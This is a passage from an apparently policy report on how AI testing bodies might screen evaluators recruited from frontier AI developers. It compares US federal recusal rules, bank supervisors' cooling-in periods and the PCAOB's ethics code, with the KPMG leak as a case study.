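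Without a general pledge, anyone who wants a longer recusal has to ask for it case by case. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren sought stricter recusal terms from Erich Hernandez-Baquero, a former executive at the defence company Raytheon nominated to a senior post buying equipment for the Space Force (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force acquisition nominee faces ethics scrutiny over defense industry ties*). A senator has some leverage over a nominee who needs the Senate's approval. Most evaluators do not need Senate approval, so a testing body that wants them to recuse themselves for two years would have to ask for that itself.

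### Permission to take part

The one-year rule is less absolute than it sounds, because the agency can authorize an official to work on a matter despite the tie. The designee has to decide whether the government's interest in her taking part outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of the agency's work. He may consider six factors under *Personal and business relationships*:

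- the nature of her relationship with the company
- the effect of the matter on the company's finances
- the importance of her role and how much discretion she would have
- the sensitivity of the matter
- the difficulty of giving the work to somebody else
- changes to her duties that would reduce the doubt

The rule's examples show how the weighing might go. In one, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has just left a brokerage house that the commission is investigating for insider trading. Even though he has cut all financial ties to the firm, the investigation is so sensitive that the designee may be unable to justify letting him join it. The designee might still let him review a routine filing by the same firm. In another example, a tax official near the end of a long audit learns that his child has become a junior manager at the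 company under audit. Because he alone knows the case well and others will review the result, the agency might let him finish.

An AI testing body could make a similar argument when it has only a few days to test a model and only one person who understands a particular kind of attack. The last factor would often help, since she might explain the attack to a colleague who then runs the test and interprets the results without her. The agency would still have to authorize this smaller role, because she would be taking part.

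An authorization cannot override section 208, which is a criminal statute. If the evaluator owns shares that the matter would affect, she needs an exemption or a waiver under that statute, or she has to sell them. Once the designee has authorized her to take part, she cannot withdraw from the matter because of the same doubts about appearances. He has to put the authorization in writing only if she asks, so an evaluator who might have to defend her work in public should ask for the reasons in writing.

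### The gatekeeper procedure

Without an authorization, the official has to stay out, and the agency needs a way to make sure she does. The Office of Government Ethics issued a model screening arrangement in 2004 that built on the memorandum by Potts. His memorandum already contained a template for the official to complete and send to her supervisor. In it, she describes the tie and the matters likely to come up, and names a substitute to handle those matters and the people who will help keep them away from her. She also promises to tell her immediate subordinates.

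Naming the substitute in advance matters because an official who chose one each time a file arrived would have to learn what the file was about, and could pick a colleague likely to reach the conclusion she wanted. Under the Department of the Interior's *Guidelines for Gatekeepers*, the gatekeeper reads everything addressed to the official, including letters, meeting requests and assignments from her superiors. He refers anything on the list only to the designated substitute, without discussing it with the official. If he is unsure whether something is on the list, he asks an ethics official rather than her.

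The substitute also needs some independence from the official he replaces. A subordinate who depends on her for promotion may guess what she would want, even if she says nothing. Potts therefore had the official arrange for another supervisor to oversee the subordinate on that matter. His template also gives her boss the option to take over the matter or choose someone outside her chain of command. In a team recruited from a few developers, the agency should also check where the substitute used to work, or it may replace one former employee of the company with another.

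Potts told officials to revise the document whenever their holdings, duties or relationships changed, and suggested recording any matter that slipped through by accident. He also warned them that completing the paperwork was not enough. A list drawn up on an evaluator's first day might name her former employer but omit a start-up that employer buys six months later.

Some of this fits a testing team poorly. An assistant can intercept a minister's letters, but an evaluator receives much of her work through shared folders, code repositories and group chats that no assistant reads first. A developer may also submit an unreleased model under a code name, which a gatekeeper without technical knowledge might not recognize. The testing body would have to restrict her access to the folders, repositories and chats, and give the gatekeeper a current list of code names as well as company names.

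### One evaluator and three assignments

Suppose an evaluator resigns from an unlisted frontier developer on March 1 and joins a federal testing body on April 1. She received no special payment. In June her manager wants her to test her former employer's new model, help with a public comparison of five companies' models, and draft a testing standard for all frontier developers.

If she owns no shares and the company owes her nothing, section 208 does not bar her from any of these assignments. The one-year rule still keeps her off the test of her former employer's model until the following March, unless the designee authorizes her to take part. He would probably find that hard to justify, because she has only just left the company, the result may influence whether it can release the model, and an evaluator has a lot of discretion in choosing attacks and deciding when to stop. He would have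 a stronger case for letting her confirm that the testing software works.

She probably should not work on the comparison either, assuming the developers supply their models under agreements with the government, because her former employer is then one of five parties. Working only on the other four models would not solve the problem. In a parallel example from the rule, a federal employee is buying a restaurant from a property developer who has also offered to lease office space to the government. The employee would be right to avoid evaluating that developer's offer or a competitor's. The agency might still have a good argument for authorizing her to take part if every experienced evaluator used to work for one of the five companies and nobody else could do the work.

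She may start drafting the testing standard immediately, because it involves no specific parties. This is strange, since the standard could shape every test her former employer faces for years, while a single test affects it only once.

If she kept even a small holding of shares in the company, section 208 would apply to the test and the comparison, and the designee could no longer clear her by authorization alone. The answer would change most for the standard, which she could not draft if it would directly and predictably affect the company's value, for example by requiring expensive new safeguards. An optional technical guide with no obvious cost might not have that effect. The section 208 restriction would last as long as she held the shares, even beyond the following March.

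If she had come from Google with $10,000 of Alphabet stock, the exemption for small holdings would lift the criminal ban on her working on the test. Under the regulations, such an exemption also authorizes work that the one-year rule would otherwise restrict. Read literally, this might leave her freer to work on the test than a colleague from Google who had sold every share, which can hardly be the intention. A careful ethics official would treat her old job as a separate tie to Google and require a separate authorization.

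A covered payment would extend her recusal from the test and the comparison until two years after she received it. The payment would not by itself keep her from drafting the standard, but section 208 might if the payment were in shares.

### How well officials keep to their recusals

Agencies took 58 disciplinary actions in 2025 for breaches of the impartiality rules, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*. This is the report's closest figure for breaches involving former employers, which the government's annual figures do not count separately. The impartiality rules also cover relatives, business partners and outside organizations. Agencies took 1,098 disciplinary actions for ethics violations of all kinds that year, nearly half of them involving misuse of position. They also reported 12 disciplinary actions for breaches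 of section 208.

These small numbers from 139 agencies do not show that officials nearly always comply, because the agencies report on themselves and the Office of Government Ethics does not independently verify their answers. An ordinary employee generally doesn't have to put a recusal in writing, so an agency may have no list of recusals to check against the files. Its ethics staff may also have little time to check. Three-quarters of the officials in charge of agency ethics programmes spent less than a quarter of their time on ethics, and 56 agencies said they needed more resources.

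Criminal prosecution is rare. Agencies referred 141 possible violations of the conflict-of-interest and financial disclosure laws to the Department of Justice in 2025. By the end of the year, the Department had accepted 8 for prosecution and declined 121, with 12 still pending. Workplace discipline was more common, with 75 of the referred cases leading to disciplinary or corrective action. In 28 cases, however, the employee left before the agency had decided what to do. An evaluator on a two-year "tour of duty" could easily leave before an investigation into her conduct was finished.

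Campaign Legal Center argues in *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies* (August 2026) that enforcement is getting weaker. It counts 274 fewer full-time ethics officials than before. Agencies also granted 249 individual waivers of section 208 in 2025, by its account nearly double the number in earlier years. The increase means that more officials worked on matters in which they had a financial interest, but not that more of them broke the law, because a waiver is a lawful exception.

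The centre also points to 418 public financial disclosure reports that officials failed to file, almost four times as many as in 2024 but only about 1 percent of the reports due. Compliance was much worse among special government employees, the temporary experts whom agencies hire for up to 130 days a year. They filed 204 of the 248 public reports they owed, or 82 percent. An ethics office cannot tell which matters to keep from an expert if it does not know what shares she owns, so an agency that hires AI specialists for short periods should get their reports before giving them any files.

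Outside scrutiny of the agencies has also weakened. The president has fired 19 of the 40 Senate-confirmed officials in executive branch oversight posts since his second term began, according to *Trump's gutting of oversight bodies makes Congress's role more critical*, a November 2026 report by the watchdog group CREW.

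## Bank supervisors: examiners hired from banks

Bank supervisors often hire from the firms they oversee, and their work resembles that of an AI testing body. Examiners read a bank's confidential records, question its managers and judge how well it controls its risks. How hard it is to keep a former banker away from her old employer depends largely on whether she is assigned from a pool of examiners or belongs to a team that watches a single bank.

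### Pools and dedicated teams

Examiners visit a small bank only from time to time. The supervisor draws a team from a pool, sends it to the bank for a few weeks and then assigns its members to other banks. In an office that covers 200 small banks, an examiner who joins ten examinations a year has about a one in twenty chance of being assigned to her former employer that year. If she is, the scheduler can easily swap her with a colleague. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has twelve regional Reserve Banks, which can lend each other examiners if one runs short.

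Bank supervisors assign dedicated teams to the largest firms. The Federal Reserve had one for each of 13 firms, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Team members met their firm's managers regularly, read its internal reports and examined parts of its business in depth. Someone who does this for several years learns which reports to distrust and whom to ask, and a substitute needs months to catch up.

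Of the 13 firms, the New York Reserve Bank supervised nine, Boston two, and Richmond and San Francisco one each. A recruit from Citigroup could therefore join any of eight other teams in New York. But a recruit from Wells Fargo could not join San Francisco's only dedicated team for a year, and the same restriction would have kept a recruit from Bank of America off Richmond's.

An AI testing body with a separate team for each of five developers could do what New York does and assign a recruit to one of the four teams that don't cover her former employer. A body that organizes its staff by skill can't do this, because a single cyber team covers every developer.

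The Federal Reserve also runs horizontal examinations, which look at one subject, such as capital or cyber security, across several firms. The 2016 review of capital had about 900 staff, so the Federal Reserve could exclude one former Citigroup employee without much trouble. Reviewers had to check each staff member for conflicts, and resolve any they found, before that person could open the working papers or data. An AI testing body could easily copy that control, but it would find it harder than the Federal Reserve to do without an excluded employee.

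### The Federal Reserve's twelve-month rule

The Federal Reserve's *Examination Personnel*, its manual section on examiners' conflicts, bars an examiner from examining any institution that employed her in the past 12 months. The bar also covers the institution's affiliates, so a recruit from a bank's insurance subsidiary cannot examine the bank. When the year ends, the Reserve Bank must decide whether her old position and new duties call for a longer bar, and record its reasons. Under the general federal rule on former employers, the covered relationship normally lapses after a year without such a review.

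During the year, her supervising officer can waive the bar after consulting the ethics official. He considers her former position and length of service, her responsibility in the examination and how much the office needs her. But he can grant the waiver only if he concludes that the assignment would create no appearance of a conflict. As written, this is stricter than the general federal rule, which lets an agency decide that its need for an employee outweighs such an appearance. Waivers for previous jobs also seem rare. Of 62 waivers that GAO reviewed from 2011 to 2015, only one concerned a previous job.

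*Appendix B* of the Chicago Fed's code of conduct applies the same 12-month restriction to supervisory work outside examinations, including investigations, enforcement actions and applications from banks. Otherwise, an examiner could stay out of her old bank's examination and still help decide whether to penalize it.

Financial ties to her old bank can extend an examiner's restriction. If she still belongs to the bank's pension plan, she must stay off its examinations unless the Reserve Bank's lawyers clear her in writing. She generally has 90 days to sell any bank shares, and the Federal Reserve gives her a credential that expires when the 90 days end. She can't examine any bank without a credential, so she loses that authority if she ignores the deadline. An AI testing body could similarly let a recruit's access to its test systems expire unless she proves she has sold her shares.

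Some recruits hold restricted shares, which they cannot sell until a certain date. The Federal Reserve can let them keep the shares temporarily, but they must not work on matters involving the issuing firm, including the parts of horizontal examinations that concern it. Before 2014, the Federal Reserve sometimes allowed supervisory staff to keep prohibited investments indefinitely if they did not work on matters affecting the firm. It ended that practice to avoid apparent conflicts as well as real ones.

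### Checking the rule against the schedule

The Federal Reserve asks candidates about conflicts before it hires them, and reviewers write a plan for resolving each one. New examiners then make a full disclosure, which ethics staff generally review within a week of hiring. The details go into a database linked to the software that schedules examinations. If a scheduler assigns an examiner to a bank that poses a conflict for her, the software flags it, and her manager and the ethics staff can remove her from the examination. This is more reliable than depending on a gatekeeper to recognize names in the mail.

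GAO found that the Federal Reserve's central staff in Washington, some of whom joined horizontal examinations, were not all in the same database, so officials relied mainly on manual checks for those who were not supervisors. Internal reviews between 2011 and 2016 had found that ethics officials at three of the four Reserve Banks had no procedure for checking examiners' disclosures before new assignments. The three banks then took steps to correct this.

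Figures on prohibited investments suggest that automatic checks find violations that might otherwise be missed. New York recorded 42 violations among staff supervising the largest firms from 2011 to 2015, while the other three Reserve Banks recorded none. New York employed most of these examiners, so it would have had more violations anyway. But it also had a system that monitored employees' brokerage accounts, and that system caught 34 of the 42. A count of zero from an office without such a system is weak evidence that its staff follow the rules.

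The other main US bank regulators are federal agencies, so the general one-year rule covers their recruits, though the agencies may not all apply it carefully. CU Times' *OCC Lacks Policies to Avoid Regulatory Capture, GAO Says* (2019) reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency did not "actively check" for financial conflicts when it staffed examinations of large banks, and that it failed to analyse data on who was arriving and leaving.

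The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, had a similar weakness with departing staff. Its policy was to review the working papers of lead examiners who joined a bank they had examined in the previous 18 months. But Dodd Frank Update reported that the agency had no process for finding out where departing employees were going, so it could not reliably tell whose papers to review.

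### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks in the euro area since 2014, together with national authorities. The ECB's *Staff Rules* (2026) set no fixed screening period for recruits. Before appointing a candidate, the ECB must assess whether her previous work creates a conflict of interest. If it does, the appointing official consults the Compliance and Governance Office. After she starts, she must report any conflict she becomes aware of to her line manager, who can take her off the matter.

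The rules for people who leave the ECB are far more exact. A senior employee who directly supervised a bank must wait a year before working for it, and the ECB can extend this to two years in exceptional cases. More junior supervisors must wait six months. To join a direct competitor of that bank, senior employees must wait six months and junior ones three. If someone worked at the ECB for four years or less, the wait cannot exceed half the time they spent there.

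The ECB has no matching restriction to keep recruits from working on their former employer's competitors, although a former banker may be biased against those banks. A euro-area supervisor could add one and still have other banks to assign her. With five frontier developers that all compete with one another, the same restriction at an AI testing body would leave a recruit from one of them with no developer to test.

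National authorities have similar freedom over recruits. *Guideline (EU) 2021/2256 of the European Central Bank* (2021) requires the ECB and each national authority that works with it to have "a mechanism" for managing conflicts that arise from a candidate's previous work. Its preamble calls for vetting more staff before they join, including people below the most senior level, to address the revolving door between supervisors and banks. PwC Legal Germany's *Revisiting The Banking Union's Common Ethics Culture* (2022) gives June 2023 as the deadline for implementing the new requirements. It also describes the relevant article as requiring a mechanism for "cooling-in", but the article prescribes no waiting period for recruits, so an authority could comply by considering each case and imposing no bar.

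An early appointment shows why barring officials only from their former employer's cases may be too narrow. Edgar Meister left the board of a Deutsche Bank fund company in September 2014, days before he joined the five-member panel that reviews the ECB's supervisory decisions when banks object. Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Deutsche Bank to supervisor at the ECB* (2014) accepted that the ECB might remove him from a Deutsche Bank case, but raised a greater concern about cases in which the ECB objected to a practice that another bank shared with Deutsche Bank.

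Meister's ruling could then have helped or hurt Deutsche Bank, his former employer, even though the bank was not a party. The group did not show that any such case arose, and Meister had also spent 14 years on the executive board of Germany's central bank, so his experience was not only commercial. But the problem would be common in AI, where developers use many of the same methods. An evaluator who decides that one company's safeguard is inadequate may also be judging a similar one she helped build at another company.

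### Article 4a and the 2026 guidelines

The EU has since put rules on supervisors' independence into law. Since 11 January 2026, Article 4a of the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law on bank licensing and supervision, has required authorities to prevent conflicts of interest through declarations, limits on trading and waiting periods for people who leave. The European Banking Authority (EBA) set out the details in its *Guidelines on supervisory independence of competent authorities under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2026). The guidelines have applied since 24 August 2026, and an authority that does not follow them has to explain why.

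Before she is hired, a candidate must declare her investments in the banks the authority supervises and in their parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. The authority may also ask about recent jobs at banks she would supervise, but it doesn't have to. The EBA's own assessment concluded that such disclosures would not be expensive, so cost was hardly the reason for making this optional. Most authorities will see her past jobs on her application anyway. The more serious omission is that the guidelines don't specify what an authority must do once it knows about those jobs.

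During the public consultation, a respondent asked the EBA to require safeguards whenever supervisors examine a bank where they used to work. The EBA made no change, replying that authorities differ in size and structure and may choose simpler arrangements if they manage the risk prudently. This reply has some merit, because an authority in a small country may have only a few people able to examine its largest bank. But the EBA could have allowed for that by setting a standard period with documented exceptions, as the Federal Reserve does.

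The guidelines are firmer about shares. If an authority tells a recruit to sell her shares, she should do so before taking office if possible, and otherwise within a reasonable time that the authority sets. The ethics office must approve the sale first. The authority must also consider EU pay rules that may require a former banker to keep shares she received as pay.

Supervisors sometimes borrow staff from other organizations. Under the guidelines, authorities should apply the same standards to people on temporary secondment and may extend them to contractors. At the ECB, staff on secondment or leave from another organization have the same obligations as permanent employees and must work solely for the ECB's benefit. These rules establish whose instructions seconded staff follow, but the staff still have an interest in being welcome when they return to the organization they came from.

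After a breach, an authority must act promptly and consider whether the breach affected any supervisory decision, a requirement the EBA added after the consultation. The authority should also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate, and it must protect staff who report breaches. If an AI testing body found that a screened evaluator had worked on her old employer's model, it could likewise have someone else repeat her part of the test.

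### Rules for joining and rules for leaving

The guidelines devote twelve numbered paragraphs to waiting periods for people who leave, including ten criteria for deciding when to lengthen them, but only one optional paragraph to previous jobs. The American rules cover the two more evenly.

| Rules | Joining from a bank | Leaving for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Every examiner stays off her former employer for 12 months; the Reserve Bank can extend or waive this | Senior examiners may not work for a bank they led the supervision of for one year |
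| ECB | Assessment of each case, with no set period | Six months to one year for a bank they supervised, or up to two years in exceptional cases; three to six months for its direct competitors |
| EBA guidelines | Declaration of investments; declaration of previous jobs optional; no set period | Minimum periods set by the directive, which authorities may lengthen if national law allows |

At the Federal Reserve, the entry rule covers more people than the ban on leaving to join a bank. The ban applies only to a senior examiner who had lead responsibility for that bank for at least two months of her final year. The Federal Reserve's *SR 21-13 / CA 21-10*, a letter on how to apply the ban, excludes people who carry out only short, periodic examinations and spend less than two months a year on a bank, so the ban mostly affects dedicated teams. But the ban carries heavier penalties. An examiner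 who breaks it faces a fine of up to $250,000, exclusion from the industry for up to five years, or both.

When an examiner leaves to join a firm that she examined in the past 12 months, the Federal Reserve also reviews her work papers on that firm for signs that the prospect of a job influenced her. It would be reasonable to do a similar review of each recruit's first examination of a former employer after her screening period ends.

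### Whether industry ties change supervision

Many examiners of the largest US firms came from finance. GAO collected data on 682 such examiners who worked at four Reserve Banks between 2011 and July 2016. It had no information on the previous employers of 320 of them, because they were hired outside that period. Of the other 362, about half (184) came from the financial industry, including law and consulting firms that mainly serve it, and 63 came from the group of largest supervised firms. During the same period, 198 examiners left, at least 80 of them for the industry. Only 14 of those who left had come from finance and returned to it.

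These numbers measure how often people move but not whether their previous jobs affected their work. The best-known research on the revolving door in banking is mostly about people who leave regulators. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used publicly available CVs to follow the careers of US federal and state bank regulators, and compared job moves with enforcement actions across states. More regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what would be expected if they were going easy on banks in return for jobs. The researchers thought it more likely that banks were paying for knowledge of complicated rules.

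*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell after it hired a former regulator, which suggests that financial firms hire former regulators partly for their skill in managing risk.

Both findings are mildly reassuring about examiners who hope to work at a bank, but they reveal little about examiners who used to work at one. An examiner looking for her next job has a reason to impress any bank that might hire her, and perhaps to look tough and expert. One who has just left a bank may trust her old colleagues too much, or dislike them, whether or not she plans to return. Lucca and his colleagues found that more people also moved into regulation when enforcement was intense, but they did not test how these recruits treated their former banks.

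A proper test would compare the findings of a bank's former employees with those of other examiners at the same bank, and would assign examiners without regard to the bank's risk. Screening makes this harder because the twelve-month rule removes nearly all the cases where the tie is fresh. Researchers could study examiners who review their former bank in the second year, but the effect may have faded by then. The case for a screening period therefore rests more on common sense and public trust than on measured harm.

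### Rotation

Screening deals with ties an examiner brings with her, but she can also become attached to a bank while supervising it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired a consultant to review its supervision. He later told Congress that it had failed to enforce requirements strictly because it deferred to the firms it supervised. Moving examiners to a different bank every few years can limit this. Examiners assigned from a pool change banks almost automatically, while a dedicated team has to plan the moves and loses some of its knowledge with each one.

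The choice of team leader matters especially. A 2016 inspector general's review, which GAO summarizes, found that individual managers in New York set the tone for their teams. Some encouraged open discussion, while others barred staff from dealing with the firm unless the manager was present. Replacing such a leader might change more than replacing several junior examiners. The Federal Reserve also uses outside review, which loses less knowledge than rotation. A committee of senior officials approves each firm's rating, and the team has to show the committee where its members disagreed.

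Europe leaves the rotation of supervisors largely to each authority. During the consultation on the 2026 guidelines, the EBA received an objection that one supervisor might examine the same subject at the same bank several times in a row. It set no limit on repeat assignments and replied that authorities can give people different tasks.

Rotation can also undo a screen if nobody checks the new assignments. Suppose a testing body hires an evaluator from one developer, assigns her to a rival's team and rotates everyone after two years. By then her one-year screening period has ended, so the new schedule may put her in charge of testing her former employer. That could be acceptable, but somebody should decide it deliberately. A review at the end of the first year, like the Federal Reserve's, would come too early to consider this assignment, so the testing body should check her past employment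 again each time it rotates staff.

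## The US audit regulator: staff hired from four large firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Of the established regulators, it is probably the closest in position to an AI testing body, because a handful of firms dominate the industry it oversees and many of its staff used to work for them. The four largest firms, known as the Big Four, are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the four firms' clients make up about 80 percent of the value of all listed companies.

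An inspector has to judge whether an auditor gathered enough evidence about, for example, a bank's estimate of its bad loans. People usually learn to do this at an audit firm, and learning to do it for the largest companies generally means working at one of the Big Four. For its report *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, searched LinkedIn in November 2019 and found more than 340 people at the PCAOB who had previously worked for a Big Four firm, equal to over 40 percent of the 838 staff budgeted that year. The count misses anyone whose profile POGO could not find. It covers all staff, and the share among inspectors is presumably higher.

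### The ethics code

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, so its staff follow its own ethics code instead of the federal rules on former employers. For their first 12 months, the *Ethics Code* bars board members and professional staff from helping to make decisions likely to have a material effect on a former employer, client or business partner. An inspector who audited a bank for KPMG may therefore have to stay out of inspecting that bank's audit, even if the bank has since moved to Deloitte.

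The 12 months start when she joins the PCAOB, and they apply to any employer she left within the previous five years. Unlike a federal official, she cannot use up the screening period by taking a year off between jobs. This closes a gap in the federal rule, though it treats someone who left a firm four years ago the same as someone who left last week.

After the 12 months, an inspector must still disclose any financial or personal interest that a reasonable person might think affects her objectivity, and withdraw from the work concerned. Staff disclose to the chair or the chair's designee, and board members to one another. A close friendship with a partner at her old firm could keep an inspector off a file in her third year, but she has to disclose it herself. The code does not require anyone to review her position when the screening period ends, whereas the Federal Reserve does.

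Nobody at the PCAOB may have a financial interest in an accounting firm, however small. The code lets staff keep a pension or health insurance from a former employer and receive profit-sharing or stock payments for work they did before they joined. Board members may receive only fixed retirement payments from an accounting firm under a standard plan, and the same limit applies to their spouses and dependents. A fixed pension does not rise when the firm has a good year, but it still depends on the firm surviving to pay it. The allowance for pensions would help few recruits to an AI testing body, because they are more likely to hold shares.

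Newcomers may also still be bound by a non-disclosure agreement with their old firm, so the PCAOB accepts that an inspector may know things about a firm that she cannot tell her colleagues. A testing body could openly state the same policy, which might reassure developers that worry about departing staff revealing their secrets.

Board members and professional staff must report their holdings in listed companies within 60 days of starting and once a year after that. The PCAOB publishes the board members' reports and keeps the others confidential. Sixty days seems slow, because an inspector could begin reviewing the audit of a company whose shares she owns before the ethics officer learns about them. That would break the code, but until she files her report, the PCAOB would depend on her to notice the conflict.

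The board can waive almost any of these rules. The applicant must ask in writing, the ethics officer evaluates the request, and the board must find that granting it would not harm the PCAOB's interests or reputation. The PCAOB then publishes the waiver, leaving out private details where necessary. This is more open than the federal system, where an authorization need not be in writing. But the code does not require the PCAOB to publish recusals, so outsiders can read about waivers but cannot check whether other staff recused themselves when the rules required it.

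### One team for each firm

Each year, the PCAOB inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. The annual group is currently the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton. The inspection team chooses a sample of completed audits, partly by risk and partly at random. It reads the auditors' work papers, interviews them and sends the firm a written comment on each problem it thinks it has found. After the firm replies, the PCAOB decides what to put in its report. Teams adapt their procedures to each firm's structure and past results, so inspectors gradually become experts on one firm.

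Because each inspection team is assigned to one firm, a recruit from Deloitte can spend her first year inspecting KPMG, EY or PwC. Suppose the PCAOB had 100 inspectors for the Big Four and had hired 25 from each firm. Even if all were in their first year, 75 could inspect any given firm, and a team of 25 would be easy to fill. In practice, most inspectors would have finished their screening periods long ago. A regulator can therefore hire nearly all its inspectors from the industry and still keep each recruit from inspecting her former firm, as long as one inspector can replace another.

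Auditors are fairly interchangeable because the Big Four all work to the same PCAOB standards, but AI evaluators are much less so. A testing body with separate teams for five developers, each needing one specialist in each of four subjects such as cyber attacks or biology, would need 20 specialists if nobody served on two teams. If it has only one biologist, organizing the staff by developer does not help, because she must join every team or leave some without a biologist.

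Some work cannot be split by firm, even at the PCAOB. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board proposed rescinding some of the quality-control standards it had adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems. All of the Big Four have a stake in that decision. Under the code, a decision has no "indirect" effect on a former employer if it affects similar organizations to the same degree. A strict reader could object that saving EY the cost of an expert is a direct effect, but the exception was presumably meant to let former auditors work on standards.

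The exception doesn't cover comparisons between firms. The PCAOB warns that its reports are not meant as a rating tool, but in recent years it has published the six annual reports at the same time, which Kramer describes as an effort to make the firms easier to compare. An inspector hired from EY who finds many faults at KPMG makes EY look better by comparison, even without reviewing any EY files.

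People who design or check the inspections also affect the inspections of every firm. The PCAOB set up an Inspections Quality Group in 2019 to examine how it conducts inspections, according to the PCAOB's *Keynote Speech at Baruch College's 14th Annual Audit Conference* (2019). A former EY partner in that group could influence inspections of EY without joining the team that inspects it.

### The KPMG leak

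In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), Sweet took confidential files with him in 2015 and gave KPMG partners the list of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, another inspector, sent him more information and later followed him to KPMG. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, still at the PCAOB, read her the names of 13 KPMG clients on that year's list. KPMG staff reviewed the work papers for seven of them, all banks, while they could still make changes, and the firm's results improved substantially. When the PCAOB later inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements, it found deficiencies in six. Wada passed on another list in February 2017. A KPMG partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her about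 an inspection, and the firm reported the leak.

KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. The SEC barred Holder from practising before it as an accountant (Brasseur, 2019). The criminal cases later failed because a 2022 appeals court decision in another case held that confidential regulatory information of this kind was not "property" under the wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported that Holder and three others who had pleaded guilty had their convictions vacated, and that prosecutors dropped the charges against Wada and a KPMG partner, both of whom a jury had convicted. Holder had already served eight months in prison. A testing body should therefore not assume that it could prosecute an employee who leaked its test plans.

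A screen against Wada's former employer would not have prevented this leak. He had come to the PCAOB from Deloitte in 2012, so any screening period had ended years earlier, and he was leaking to a different firm. In January 2017 he sent Holder his résumé and told her he was trying to "sell [himself] to KPMG", according to POGO. He offered as references KPMG auditors whose work he had inspected. Anger may also have motivated him, because the SEC's order describes his anger at missing a promotion shortly before he passed on the 2016 list.

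The ethics code requires an inspector to disclose an accounting firm's name and withdraw from all matters directly affecting it before negotiating for a job there. Negotiating means having an interview, discussing an offer or accepting one. Sending a résumé to a group of employers does not count by itself. The rule does not require an inspector to disclose that she hopes a firm will hire her one day, although that hope already gives her a reason to please the firm. Sweet testified that one PCAOB employee sent him a résumé and then was lenient with KPMG in an inspection.

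Even a complete recusal would not have stopped Wada, because the PCAOB had already assigned him to another firm when he passed on the 2016 list. By Sweet's account, Wada got the list by opening the KPMG team's planning files on the PCAOB's internal system. The PCAOB had assigned inspectors to different firms without fully restricting their access to other teams' files. A testing body would face the same risk with its list of planned attacks, because a developer that saw the list in advance could train its model to resist only those attacks.

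The PCAOB had still not fully solved the problem several years later. Kalorama Legal Services' *Report on the Corporate Governance of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2021), a review for the SEC, found that the PCAOB restricted some document collections and could trace who had opened a file, but that nobody monitored those records in real time. The PCAOB also had no system to prevent staff from e-mailing the documents outside the organization. Its internal reviewers completed a study of user access controls in January 2022.

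KPMG changed its hiring after the scandal and told POGO that it no longer recruits directly from its regulators, or directly hires anyone who worked on KPMG matters as a regulator. AI developers could make the same promise about evaluators who test their models. Doing so would remove much of the temptation but make a job at the testing body less attractive to people who expect to return to industry.

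### Evidence on whether the rules work

Research on auditors, like most research on bank regulators, focuses more on people who leave the regulator than on people who join it. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality* describes a study of 104 people who had inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB and then took senior jobs at large audit firms. Firms with more deficiencies hired more of these people and later had fewer deficiencies. The improvement did not appear in the year the hires arrived, which suggests that most of them brought useful skills rather than a stolen list like Sweet's.

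Research by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee is more directly relevant to recruits. According to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, they found subtle effects of industry ties at the SEC and suggested that newly hired regulators might need a cooling-off period. The PCAOB already has a 12-month cooling-off period, but their research does not show whether that is long enough.

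In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 20 percent of the Big Four audits it examined, meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. In the 2025 inspections, published in August 2026, the figure was 8 percent. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 percent. Kramer calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the overall drop was random, and suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that the inspectors had proposed.

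Kramer admits that this is speculation. He calculates that luck is an unlikely explanation, but the firms may have improved, or the PCAOB may have chosen easier audits to inspect. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY. His chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also used to work there, and the chief accountant can rule on a firm's request to review an inspection finding. Kramer wants Congress to ask whether all three stayed out of decisions about EY's report, and is surprised that neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has addressed the question.

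The 12-month bar probably did not apply to Logothetis, who retired from EY in 2019 (PCAOB, 2026) and joined the board in February 2026, outside the five-year limit. The code's general principles forbid conduct that creates an appearance of lost objectivity, but Kramer thinks it is unclear whether they required him to withdraw. A five-year limit works well enough for someone who spent two years at a firm early in her career, but it is hard to see why the sixth year should make such a difference for someone who spent four decades there. The PCAOB could have avoided much of the doubt by listing the recused board members and senior staff with each inspection report.

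### The board in 2026

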